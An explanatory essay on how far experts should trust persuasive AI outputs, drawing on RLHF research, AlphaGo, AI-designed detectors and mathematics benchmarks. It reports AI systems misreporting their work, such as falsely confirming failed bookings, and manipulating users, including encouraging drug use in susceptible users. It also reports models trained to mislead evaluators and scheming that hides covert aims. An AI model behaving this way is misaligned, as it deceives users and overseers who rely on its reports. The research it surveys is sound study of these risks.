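# Expert Skepticism as a Defense Against Persuasive or Manipulative AI

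## The problem: a strange claim with a very good case

Expert skepticism toward AI means withholding belief from an AI system's claim even when the case for it looks good. It is a possible defense because developers train many AI systems partly on people's approval, which may make the systems more convincing without making them more accurate. But a specialist who rejects every surprising claim will also reject the true ones.

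A hypothetical chemist asks an AI system for a cheaper way to make a drug ingredient. The system replies with a fluent ten-page argument for a route that chemists consider impossible. Two compounds that do not react, according to every textbook, will supposedly combine in good yield in a solvent and at a pressure that nobody uses. The argument includes a step-by-step mechanism, energy estimates, references to work in neighbouring fields, and an explanation of why earlier attempts failed (mostly traces of water). She reads it twice looking for a mistake and finds none. The route depends on a short-lived intermediate that nobody has observed, but the argument for the intermediate is good too. She is more or less convinced. Testing the route would take a month and a pressure vessel that her lab doesn't own.

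This is an unconventional output, meaning a claim, plan, proof or design from an AI that departs from what experts in the field accept or expect. The chemist can make two mistakes. If the reaction doesn't work and she believes it does, she makes a false acceptance, the acceptance of an output that is wrong or harmful. She loses a month, or much more if she skips the trial and plans production around the claim, and an untried mixture under pressure can also hurt someone. If the reaction does work and she dismisses the argument, she makes a false rejection, the rejection of an output that is right, and the cheap route stays undiscovered, perhaps for decades.

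She will probably find out about a false acceptance, because at some point the reaction will fail in front of her, but she will probably never find out about a false rejection. She could eliminate false acceptances by refusing every strange claim, but then she would refuse every discovery too. Raising her threshold (how convinced she must be before she accepts a claim) only trades false acceptances for false rejections. To make fewer of both, she has to get better at telling true claims from false ones.

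### How a model learns from approval

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, its developers feed it an enormous body of writing and it learns the patterns. They then shape what it produces. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the need for it by comparison with games. A game's score gives a learning system a reward to aim for. Nobody knows how to write down a score for a good answer, but people can pick the better of two answers.

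Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break the method into three steps. People evaluate samples of the model's output, often by choosing between two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those evaluations. Then they adjust the language model so that its outputs score as highly as possible with the reward model. Leaving out the details, the adjustment tries to maximize

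average of [ r(x) − penalty ]

where x is an output, r(x) is the rating that the reward model predicts for it, and the penalty grows as the model drifts away from its starting point. Correctness does not appear in that expression. It gets in only to the extent that raters noticed it and preferred it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and how the reward model scores it. Training directly optimizes the reward model's score. The reward model imitates the raters' judgments, including their weaknesses, and the raters are a less expensive substitute for slower and better judges. Raters in a hurry overlook subtle errors, and Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Hiring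 professional chemists as raters would help with the crude mistakes, but it would also train the model to produce answers that convince professional chemists.

Developers don't train models only on approval. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on something that can be checked objectively, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. A model might well have learned a lot of sound reasoning that way before it wrote to the chemist. But nobody can check an untried reaction without running it, and she doesn't know which kind of training most shaped the ten pages in front of her.

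### Sycophancy and scheming

The chemist is worse off with a sycophantic model than with one that merely makes mistakes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the person it is talking to, and Bengio and colleagues include cases where this means giving inaccurate or harmful information. If the chemist mentioned that she hoped for a cheap route, a sycophantic model might describe one even if none existed.

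Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not give it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. To an outsider, he looks as law-abiding as an honest trader, and more skilled. According to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for such behaviour, scheming is possible when a system has goals its developer did not intend, pursues them consistently across many situations, and knows enough about its own circumstances to act on them. A scheming system might have the goal of getting the chemist's lab to acquire certain equipment, or it might give her excellent advice for a year so that it can use her trust later.

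The researcher Ajeya Cotra put both in one story in a 2021 guest post for the blog Cold Takes. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child asks each candidate to explain a strategy and picks the one whose explanation makes the most sense. Some candidates are Saints, who really want to help. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or Schemers, who want the company for themselves. All of them can give an explanation that makes sense to an eight-year-old, so the child can't tell them apart by interviewing them. The child stands for the people training a powerful model, and the interview stands for the training. The chemist is much better placed than the child because she knows a great deal of chemistry, but her knowledge of this particular reaction ends at about the point where she needs it.

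People disagree about how much weight to put on scheming. A year ago, in September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that models then in use could suddenly start scheming in significantly harmful ways, but that it expected the potential for this to grow as AIs took on longer and more consequential tasks.

The chemist has this problem even if the model has no hidden aims, because it can still be fluently wrong. A case can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, suggests (more as a hunch than a result) that persuasion often works by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. Every reference in the ten pages could be real and accurately described, but they might leave out three papers in which somebody tried nearly the same conditions and got nothing.

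### The argument for distrust

Put together, the worry runs as follows.

1. Training on human approval rewards outputs that convince people.
2. Experts judge worst where a claim departs from what they know.
3. So convincing and correct come apart most on unconventional outputs.
4. So an expert's readiness to accept novel claims can be exploited.

Few people dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to convince. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from what people approved rather than from what was good, so a model can benefit from any gap between the two. Researchers disagree about how far models act on this incentive in practice. Wen and colleagues report evidence that they do, while *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a critique of their experiments, rejects the set-up but accepts that the incentive is real. Apollo Research's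 *Scheming research* page summarizes a July 2026 paper which found that the reinforcement learning developers use in production increases reward-seeking, meaning that models do more of whatever they believe their grader rewards.

Casper and colleagues say that people give poor feedback on outputs that are hard to evaluate, even with full information and plenty of time. They class this as a fundamental limitation that better RLHF cannot fully remove. But strangeness alone doesn't make a claim hard to evaluate, since a bizarre claim may be testable in five minutes, while an orthodox 300-page proof may be hard to judge. The chemist's case is hard because she has lost her usual cross-checks. She normally knows roughly what yield to expect and what a wrong number looks like. At this pressure and in this solvent she doesn't, so she must judge largely by how coherent the argument is. Polish is a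 poor guide in that situation. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that people tend to assume polished answers are correct and that even experts on AI fall for false ones.

The four steps leave out the possibility that raters may well dislike strange claims. If they do, training on their approval pushes a model towards the conventional, and it will produce fewer strange claims. That is partly reassuring, but the strange claims that still earn approval will be the ones with a case good enough to overcome the raters' resistance, and nothing in the process guarantees that those claims are true. The chemist would see few odd proposals, and nearly all of them would be very well argued.

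How strongly a convincing case for such a claim suggests that the claim is correct depends on how a model's habits carry over from questions people can check to questions they can't. According to Cotra, optimists tend to think that a model rewarded for honest answers where humans can verify them will probably keep answering honestly where humans are confused or mistaken. If so, the system's record on ordinary chemistry should give the chemist some reassurance. Pessimists tend to expect that training will more easily produce a model that behaves well for reasons other than honesty, in which case that record is much weaker evidence. This is probably the most important disagreement behind the argument, and reasoning alone won't settle it.

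Exploitation doesn't have to be intentional. A schemer might pick a novel claim because the expert can't check it, but a model that has only learned what gets approved can end up exploiting the same weakness.

### A weaker claim and a stronger one

People who accept the four steps can draw two quite different conclusions from them.

The weaker claim is that being convinced by a model is less evidence of truth when the model is optimized for approval. The chemist should still think the reaction is more likely after reading the ten pages than before, but she should raise her estimate less than if a trusted colleague had given her the same pages.

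The stronger claim is that being convinced by some outputs is evidence that they are false, because false outputs of that kind convince people more often than true ones do. On that view, if the chemist finds no flaw, she should think the reaction *less* likely than she did when she started.

The four steps support only the weaker claim. Convincing outputs can be wrong, so how convincing an output is tracks its truth only loosely, but the two are still connected. The stronger claim requires showing that, for at least some recognisable kind of output, the more convincing ones are less likely to be correct. This could happen, for example, because an honest case for a real but odd reaction has to admit its gaps, whereas the author of a false case can shape it to be as persuasive as possible. But that is a further premise, which needs its own evidence and a little arithmetic.

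In philosophy, an undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Someone who learns that a thermometer is broken stops trusting its reading of 30 degrees but doesn't conclude that it is cold. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal Philosophy & Technology, argues that widespread and highly persuasive AI arguments would in this way undercut beliefs formed through argument. That is close to the weaker claim, since it gives the chemist a reason to discount the ten pages but no reason to count them against the reaction.

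If only the weaker claim holds, she should read the argument, discount it and look for other evidence. If the stronger claim holds for outputs like this one, feeling persuaded is a warning sign, and she might have done better not to read the argument.

### The case for letting arguments work

The opposite worry, that experts will become too skeptical, deserves equal weight. Fields advance because experts let good arguments for odd ideas change their minds. This works because arguments that seem sound to experts have usually been sound. A clever speaker can convince most laypeople of nearly anything in chemistry, so their being convinced is weak evidence that a claim is true, and they are fairly sensible to keep their existing views. If experts come to regard their own conviction the same way, they will change their minds rarely, and often for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.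 Research would slow down, and not only where AI is involved, because a chemist who has learned to distrust the feeling of being persuaded will probably also distrust it when a graduate student persuades her.

The loss would also include the most valuable contributions AI systems could make. A system that only tells the chemist what she would have expected is just a convenience. If such systems do make discoveries, these will look much like the ten pages, at least at first.

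A further objection is that a system good enough to fool experts would have to know more chemistry than they do, so it would be sensible to listen to it. This has some merit, because writing a convincing argument about an exotic reaction takes knowledge, and knowledge makes true conclusions more likely. But having that knowledge doesn't show that the system used it to find the truth rather than to make the case.

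A related objection is that human arguments are also selected for persuasiveness. Scientists write papers to get past referees and grant proposals to win over panels, and nobody infers that chemists should stop believing papers. This objection is fair, and a good reason to be wary of the stronger claim. The difference is partly in the effort and risk involved. A colleague who wrote ten careful pages in favour of an impossible reaction would have spent weeks on them and staked some reputation, which is a sign that the idea survived scrutiny by someone with something to lose. An AI system can produce the ten pages in minutes, and as many more as anyone asks for.

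The chemist shouldn't believe the argument just because it is good or reject it just because it is strange. She can find out what the system's training selected for and how often claims of this kind have turned out right, then use both to judge how strongly her being convinced suggests that the claim is true. She can ask how flattery or deception would exploit her openness, and how well people like her resist it. She can look for a test whose result doesn't depend on the AI's explanation, and get another person or system to argue the other side. If no test is available, she still has to decide what to believe and what to do. She can also keep track of the claims she rejects, so that she sometimes finds out what she missed by being cautious.

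## Find out what the output was selected for

The system that wrote the chemist's ten pages could have written many other answers. Something in its training, or in how somebody used it, led it to write this one. If she finds out what that was, she will know what the answer is likely to do well and what kind of mistake is likely to remain in it.

Suppose a chemist gets the same seemingly impossible reaction from three systems. The first is a chat model trained largely on people's ratings, so its suggestion was selected for human approval. The second is a robotic laboratory that ran 5,000 combinations of solvent and pressure and listed the ones with the best yields, so its suggestion was selected for measured yield. The third is a search program that discards every route that breaks a fixed list of rules, such as that the atoms on both sides must balance, so its suggestion was selected for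 following those rules.

If the chat model suggested the reaction, its strangeness is a reason for caution, because nothing selected for reactions that work over ones that don't. If the laboratory suggested it, the strangeness hardly matters, because the reaction apparently happened and no chemist's opinion affected whether it made the list. She should worry about the instruments instead, because if one reading in a thousand is falsely high, 5,000 runs will produce about five false successes, probably all near the top of the list. If the search program suggested it, she knows little more than that the route obeys the rules, and many reactions that balance on paper never occur.

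### An experiment on approval

Researchers often cite the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence of how selection by approval affects a model. The experiment had an unusually direct design but later turned out to have serious faults.

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they had the right answers. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, the model wrote a short Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

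Wen and colleagues then applied RLHF to two small open models. For reading, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments in this task, and the other imitated the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. For programming, they didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how people check programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each time, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward imitated a human rater fairly well. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between human raters.

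Finally, people judged the models' outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading task. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code and write their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

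| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong answers were. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two options is worse than chance.

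The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs produced after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones, made more errors after the training than before (between 71% and 90%, depending on the set-up).

Wen and colleagues also examined how wrong answers got past evaluators. Before RLHF, the reading model often argued badly for a wrong answer, for example by switching to the other option partway through or inventing an irrelevant quotation. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but the evidence fit its argument. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, and its arguments were consistent, with subtler causal errors. The programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on testing,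 and wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests the evaluators wrote. In one case, a program that passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests got past its evaluator, while an earlier, tidier program that passed 58.3% failed on the first try.

For comparison, the researchers also trained versions on correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing because training had not rewarded good explanations, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. Someone choosing between the reading models by the quality of their arguments would have picked the less accurate one.

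Looking inside the models didn't help either. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and they caught it with almost perfect accuracy using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues improved the method, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

### The faults in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported what they had found in the experiment's code. They had wanted to build on the work. When they reran the reading task, each trained model gave the same answer almost every time. About 98% of its answers were A in some runs and B in others.

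The likely reason was that the model received only a small part of the story. The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the argument. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't recognise it, and training could improve little except how the argument sounded.

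They then repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and made some smaller changes. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%.

The repair doesn't isolate the cause of the original pattern, in which the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell. When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-story faults back but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern did not return. The missing story therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but the older model or the other changes must also have contributed to the pattern. The researchers ran short of computing power and did not investigate further. More importantly, they did not repeat the human study,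 so it is unknown whether the 72% model's remaining wrong answers were more convincing than before.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters often lack the full context too. This reply has some merit, but the critics have the stronger case. The paper presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF without mentioning the missing story, and most developers who noticed such a fault would fix it.

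The faults in the training don't change the finding that those evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. The faults affected the programming result less than the reading result, but the code still truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to follow. The experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading. It supports the narrower claim that if a model can't work out the truth and its judge can't recognise it, training on the judge's approval produces better arguments for answers that are no more accurate.

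That narrower finding is especially bad news for the chemist. For most questions, a developer can supply the information needed to check an answer. Nobody has that information for a reaction that has never been run, so a rater who scores an argument about it is in much the same position as that reward model without the story. She can still hope that habits the model learned on answerable questions carry over, and the 72% result is mildly encouraging on that point, although it comes from a reading test.

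### Users' feedback, and later results

One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had already found stronger effects from a different source of approval. Developers usually pay raters to compare outputs, but they can also train models directly on users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, which are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-trained model on this kind of feedback in four imagined services: a therapy chatbot, a booking assistant, an adviser on risky choices and a chatbot for political questions. Other language models simulated the users.

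Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When the booking tool failed, the assistant learned to tell the user the booking had gone through, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea, because users reacted badly to hearing about errors. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and theft in users who wanted encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to identify and encourage those users while giving the other 98% normal advice.

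The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on safety tests but made little difference to the models' behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation.

No real people took part in the experiment, and the simulated susceptible users came with background descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent, which presumably made them easier to spot than real ones would be. Still, given this result, the chemist can't conclude that a system will give her good advice just because it has given a colleague nothing but good advice. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for users' feedback has already led production systems to mislead people, but doubt that anyone has shown the same for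 ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

Later work points in the same direction but doesn't settle the question. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF and counts empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After RLHF, more than 80% of the replies got the top rating, a 48% increase over the baseline, and all four became substantially more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is more theoretical. It gives conditions that link the preference data to a bias in the reward, and that bias to a drift in the model's behaviour, which suggests that developers could look for the problem in their data before they train on it.

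Wen et al. and Williams et al. used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. The July 2026 paper on reward-seeking after production training, which Apollo Research summarizes, is closer to current practice, but a model can seek reward without misleading anyone. Repeating the human study on a current model, with the story left in, would be more useful than all of these.

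### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a five-game match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was one that hardly any professional would have considered, and several commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind later said that the program had calculated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and strong players came to admire the move.

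AlphaGo selected move 37 for its estimated chance of winning, not for anyone's approval. It had learned first by imitating strong human players and then by playing against itself, with only wins and losses as the reward. During a match, it searched through possible continuations and estimated how likely each was to end in a win. The imitation made it less likely to consider strange moves, much as human raters resist strange claims, but move 37 won out because its estimated chance of winning was higher. A better argument can persuade raters to accept a strange claim, but move 37 came with no argument.

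The win alone is weak evidence that the move was good, because the game lasted more than 200 moves and any of them might have decided it. A better reason to trust the move was that a huge number of finished games had shaped the program's judgment. Even that didn't justify concluding from game two that all of AlphaGo's strange moves were brilliant. In the fourth game, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had not expected, and AlphaGo replied with a series of moves that also looked like mistakes. This time they were mistakes, and Lee won.

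### Detectors that looked ridiculous

The rules of Go define the game completely, so a computer can play it to the end and get exactly the same result as on a real board. In chemistry, as in most of science, the nearest equivalent is a simulator, which leaves out some of what happens in reality.

The best example is probably the design of gravitational-wave detectors. These instruments send laser light along arms several kilometres long and look for changes in length smaller than a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; journal publication 2025) described a search for better layouts. The search used a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers with up to several hundred adjustable settings. Making a mirror fully transparent in effect removes it, so the same grid can represent an enormous number of different instruments.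 A simulator called Finesse calculated each design's sensitivity, and an optimizer repeatedly adjusted the settings to increase it, with penalties for designs whose laser power would damage the parts.

A computer search that took about 1.5 million hours of processor time produced 50 layouts that beat the planned LIGO Voyager detector, even with Voyager's own settings tuned for the same targets. At the best frequencies, the improvement was between two and five times.

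Rana Adhikari, who had spent years improving the LIGO detector, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the early outputs looked alien, with no sense of symmetry or beauty. He said he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The group took months to understand one trick, an extra three-kilometre ring in which the light circulates before it reaches the detector. The trick probably relies on ideas for reducing noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

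The physicists had to work out the case for the design themselves, so their sense that it was absurd mostly reflected how much it differed from what people usually build, and was weak evidence of whether it would work. The search did not use human approval to choose designs, so there was no reason to suspect that this one had been selected for being persuasive.

Nobody has built one of these detectors, so they have been selected only for their calculated performance. A smaller design from Krenn's group, for a new way to entangle particles that have never interacted, has been tested. When a student showed it to Krenn, he was convinced that it must be wrong. A separate mathematical analysis supported it, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma in Nanjing built the experiment, which worked.

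### If the simulator is wrong

An optimizer moves towards whatever scores well. If the simulator overrates an odd arrangement, the search will tend to settle on it, and the result will look just as strange as a real discovery would.

Krenn and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. Their simulator calculated sensitivity at 100 separate frequencies across the target range, because with fewer, the search produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at the tested frequencies that would have been nearly useless in between. Some of their simplified designs also had unacceptably high thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors' coatings. The search had not counted that noise, so it did not penalize very short cavities with tiny mirrors, where the noise is high. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized again.

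The group's own web page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, lists noise sources that the search leaves out, including heat in the mirrors' suspensions and the gravity of masses moving nearby. It warns that adding them may change which layouts are best. Some of the beam splitters would also need to be accurate to about 0.1%.

A simulator can therefore be gamed in much the same way as a reward model, but an expert is far better placed to catch a simulator's mistakes than those of human raters. Outputs selected by human judgment tend to contain the errors people miss, and the chemist has roughly the same blind spots as a trained rater. A simulator lets through the errors it can't detect, such as a short cavity that gets too noisy, which a physicist who has worked on thermal noise for 20 years may well spot at once. Her knowledge is a fairly independent test of the simulator's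 choices, much more so than of other experts' preferences.

This advantage shrinks as the simulator becomes a learned model. Full simulation is slow, and *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) showed how a neural network can do much of the work instead. The network imitates the simulator as a reward model imitates raters, and its mistakes need not make physical sense. An expert reviewing a design from such a search can ask whether the full simulator also scored the final version.

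### What a mechanical check covers

A mechanical check selects only for the property it tests. For example, a program that verifies formal proofs can guarantee that a theorem follows from its premises, but not that it is the theorem the mathematician wanted.

The programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment, which rewarded a model for code that passed tests, shows that the effect of such training depends on what the tests cover. When the reward used only the two easiest tests, the programs got better at fooling people. When the model had to pass every test in the dataset, the programs themselves improved, and evaluators' confidence matched more closely how often they were right. So if developers assure the chemist that they trained a model on verified answers, she can conclude little until she knows what the verification covered, and it almost certainly did not cover her reaction.

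### Sorting a system that mixes them

Many chat models fit more than one category because developers train them on both verifiable answers and people's ratings of the explanations. The chemist would most like an explanation that sounds weak when its conclusion is wrong, but neither kind of training directly rewards that.

It makes more sense to sort the parts of an output than to sort the system. For the ten pages, a reasonable guess might look like this:

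| Part of the ten pages | What probably selected it | Mistake likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy estimates, if the system ran a chemistry program | A simulated outcome | A bad approximation, or the wrong inputs |
| Energy estimates, if it simply wrote them down | Approval | Plausible numbers that nobody calculated |
| References | A check, if training tested that cited papers exist | Real papers, chosen one-sidedly |
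| The step-by-step mechanism | Approval, plus habits from verified problems | A weak step that reads well |
| The claim that the reaction works | Nothing that depended on the reaction | Any |

The last row is the one she cares about, and good entries higher up can distract her from it. A correct energy calculation for step three doesn't mean step four is correct.

Selection also happens after training. The system may have drafted 200 routes and shown her the one that a reward model scored highest, which is selection by approval however well the drafting model was trained. If it ran all 200 through a simulator and showed her the one that did best, that is selection by a simulated outcome. She may have done some of the selecting herself, by asking again each time an answer seemed weak and stopping at the first one that seemed strong. And if a colleague forwarded the ten pages because they were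 so impressive, they were selected partly for being impressive.

She can start with what the developer publishes about the model's training, though this is usually too general to settle much. Questions about the particular output are more useful. Did the system run a program, and can she have the input files? How many alternatives did it consider, and what ranked them? She should look for the answers in logs and files rather than ask the model, because its account of how it reached a conclusion is another explanation of the kind that people rated in training. If she can't find out, she should assume the output was selected for human approval and discount the argument accordingly.

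## Estimate how often such outputs prove right

Before the chemist weighs the argument for her reaction, she needs a base rate, the share of such outputs that turn out to be right. If half of all AI proposals for supposedly impossible reactions worked, a decent argument would justify a month in the lab. If one in a thousand worked, even a superb argument might not, because the other 999 would probably include several superb arguments too. She can't learn the base rate by reading her ten pages more carefully, because they would be the same in both cases.

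A base rate has to come from a batch of outputs that someone has graded in full. Ideally, someone fixes the list of questions in advance, runs the system on all of them, and has competent judges grade every answer. The base rate is then the share of answers that are right. Most of the good batches come from research mathematics, where specialists can usually agree on whether a proof is correct without building anything.

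### Announced successes

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These are questions posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects more than a thousand of them on a website. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists all ten as published solutions that GPT-5 found, and explains that solutions to Erdős problems are so scattered that it can be very hard to tell whether a problem is still open.

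Even ten genuine solutions wouldn't tell us the success rate without the number of problems attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". In August 2026 OpenAI published ten more proofs, this time checked by computer, and put the cost of each at less than $2,000. But Willison (2026) noticed that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The success rate would be 50% if there were ten such failures and about 1% if there were a thousand.

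### A sweep of 700 problems

Google DeepMind published a much more useful batch of answers. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to the answers.

The team didn't have enough experts to judge 700 proofs, so Aletheia's own verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, screened them first and passed 212. Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly cut these to 27 promising candidates. Specialists then checked the 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when they couldn't tell whether a correct result was new. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. The team graded the other 200 as follows.

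| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but missing the point of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| "Meaningfully correct" | 13 | 6.5% |

31.5% of the answers were technically correct, but most of those relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend and that often made it trivial. Usually this happened because a definition was ambiguous. Sometimes the website had left something out, and in one case Erdős's own wording was faulty.

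Nine of the 13 meaningfully correct answers already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solution in five cases, and in the other four it had apparently worked out its own before people discovered an earlier one. That leaves four new results, or 2% of the 200. The paper's first version counted five, and an earlier internal count had nine. The count fell because people kept finding earlier solutions, not because they found mistakes. One of the problems was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

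The right rate depends on what the expert wants. A mathematician looking for discoveries would use 2%. The chemist wants a cheap route and would be delighted to find it in a forgotten patent from 1974, so she has no reason to leave out rediscoveries. But technical correctness isn't enough for her, because a reaction that yields only a trace of the product is like a valid proof of the wrong statement. The nearest figure for her is 6.5%.

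The rate also depends on the stage at which she receives the output. The 6.5% applies to answers that had passed the system's own check. If all 13 good answers were among the 27 candidates, as seems likely, then about half of the answers that passed a mathematician's quick look were good. The rate for unscreened answers was at least 1.9% (13 out of 700), and may have been higher, because no person graded the 488 that the verifier rejected.

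Graders can disagree even in mathematics. When five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to one problem, four accepted it and the fifth rejected it because an important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without further detail. They still disagreed after debating it.

### First Proof

Nobody can be sure which Erdős problems are already solved. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, avoids this problem by using questions whose answers its contributors have found but not published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first round of ten questions in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could enter, and many groups did. The organisers didn't grade the entries or check that the AI systems had worked without help, so there are no official scores. OpenAI said that people had picked some of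 its entries as the best of a few attempts.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes much stricter rules for the second round. Each problem had to require a nonstandard idea and have a proof of at most eight pages. Gilbert, who wrote one of the candidate problems, reports in *First Proof, Second Proof* that contributors prepared about 20. In April they tested these on leading models, under terms that stopped the AI companies from keeping the questions. The organisers dropped two that followed quickly from existing papers, and the models solved none of the ten they finally chose.

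The organisers then ran four systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses from academic teams, meaning programs that repeatedly call publicly available models and have them check the answers. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions much as they would for a journal, with at least two on each. They knew the systems only by random animal names. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

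The best system, ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six of the ten problems. A technical fault stopped it from answering one, so six of its nine answers were good. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, ranks the team from the University of California, Los Angeles second, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro third and Princeton's system last. Between them, the four systems solved seven problems.

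The referees also reported mistakes that a human specialist would rarely make. The systems tended to work through the routine parts of a proof in detail and then hurry over the hardest step, sometimes asserting that it followed from "standard arguments". A specialist would normally do the reverse. Some solutions cited papers that don't contain the results attributed to them. Several answers to one problem borrowed phrases, terminology and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. The organisers say they would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human's work. The chemist should therefore worry most about the intermediate that nobody has observed, however careful the work on the easier steps.

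The failures are at least as informative as the scores about unconventional outputs. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Three of the systems solved the problem with the borrowed phrasing, all by adapting the earlier proof. But one system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. Ten problems are too few to estimate a separate success rate for unconventional outputs, but it is presumably lower than the overall rate.

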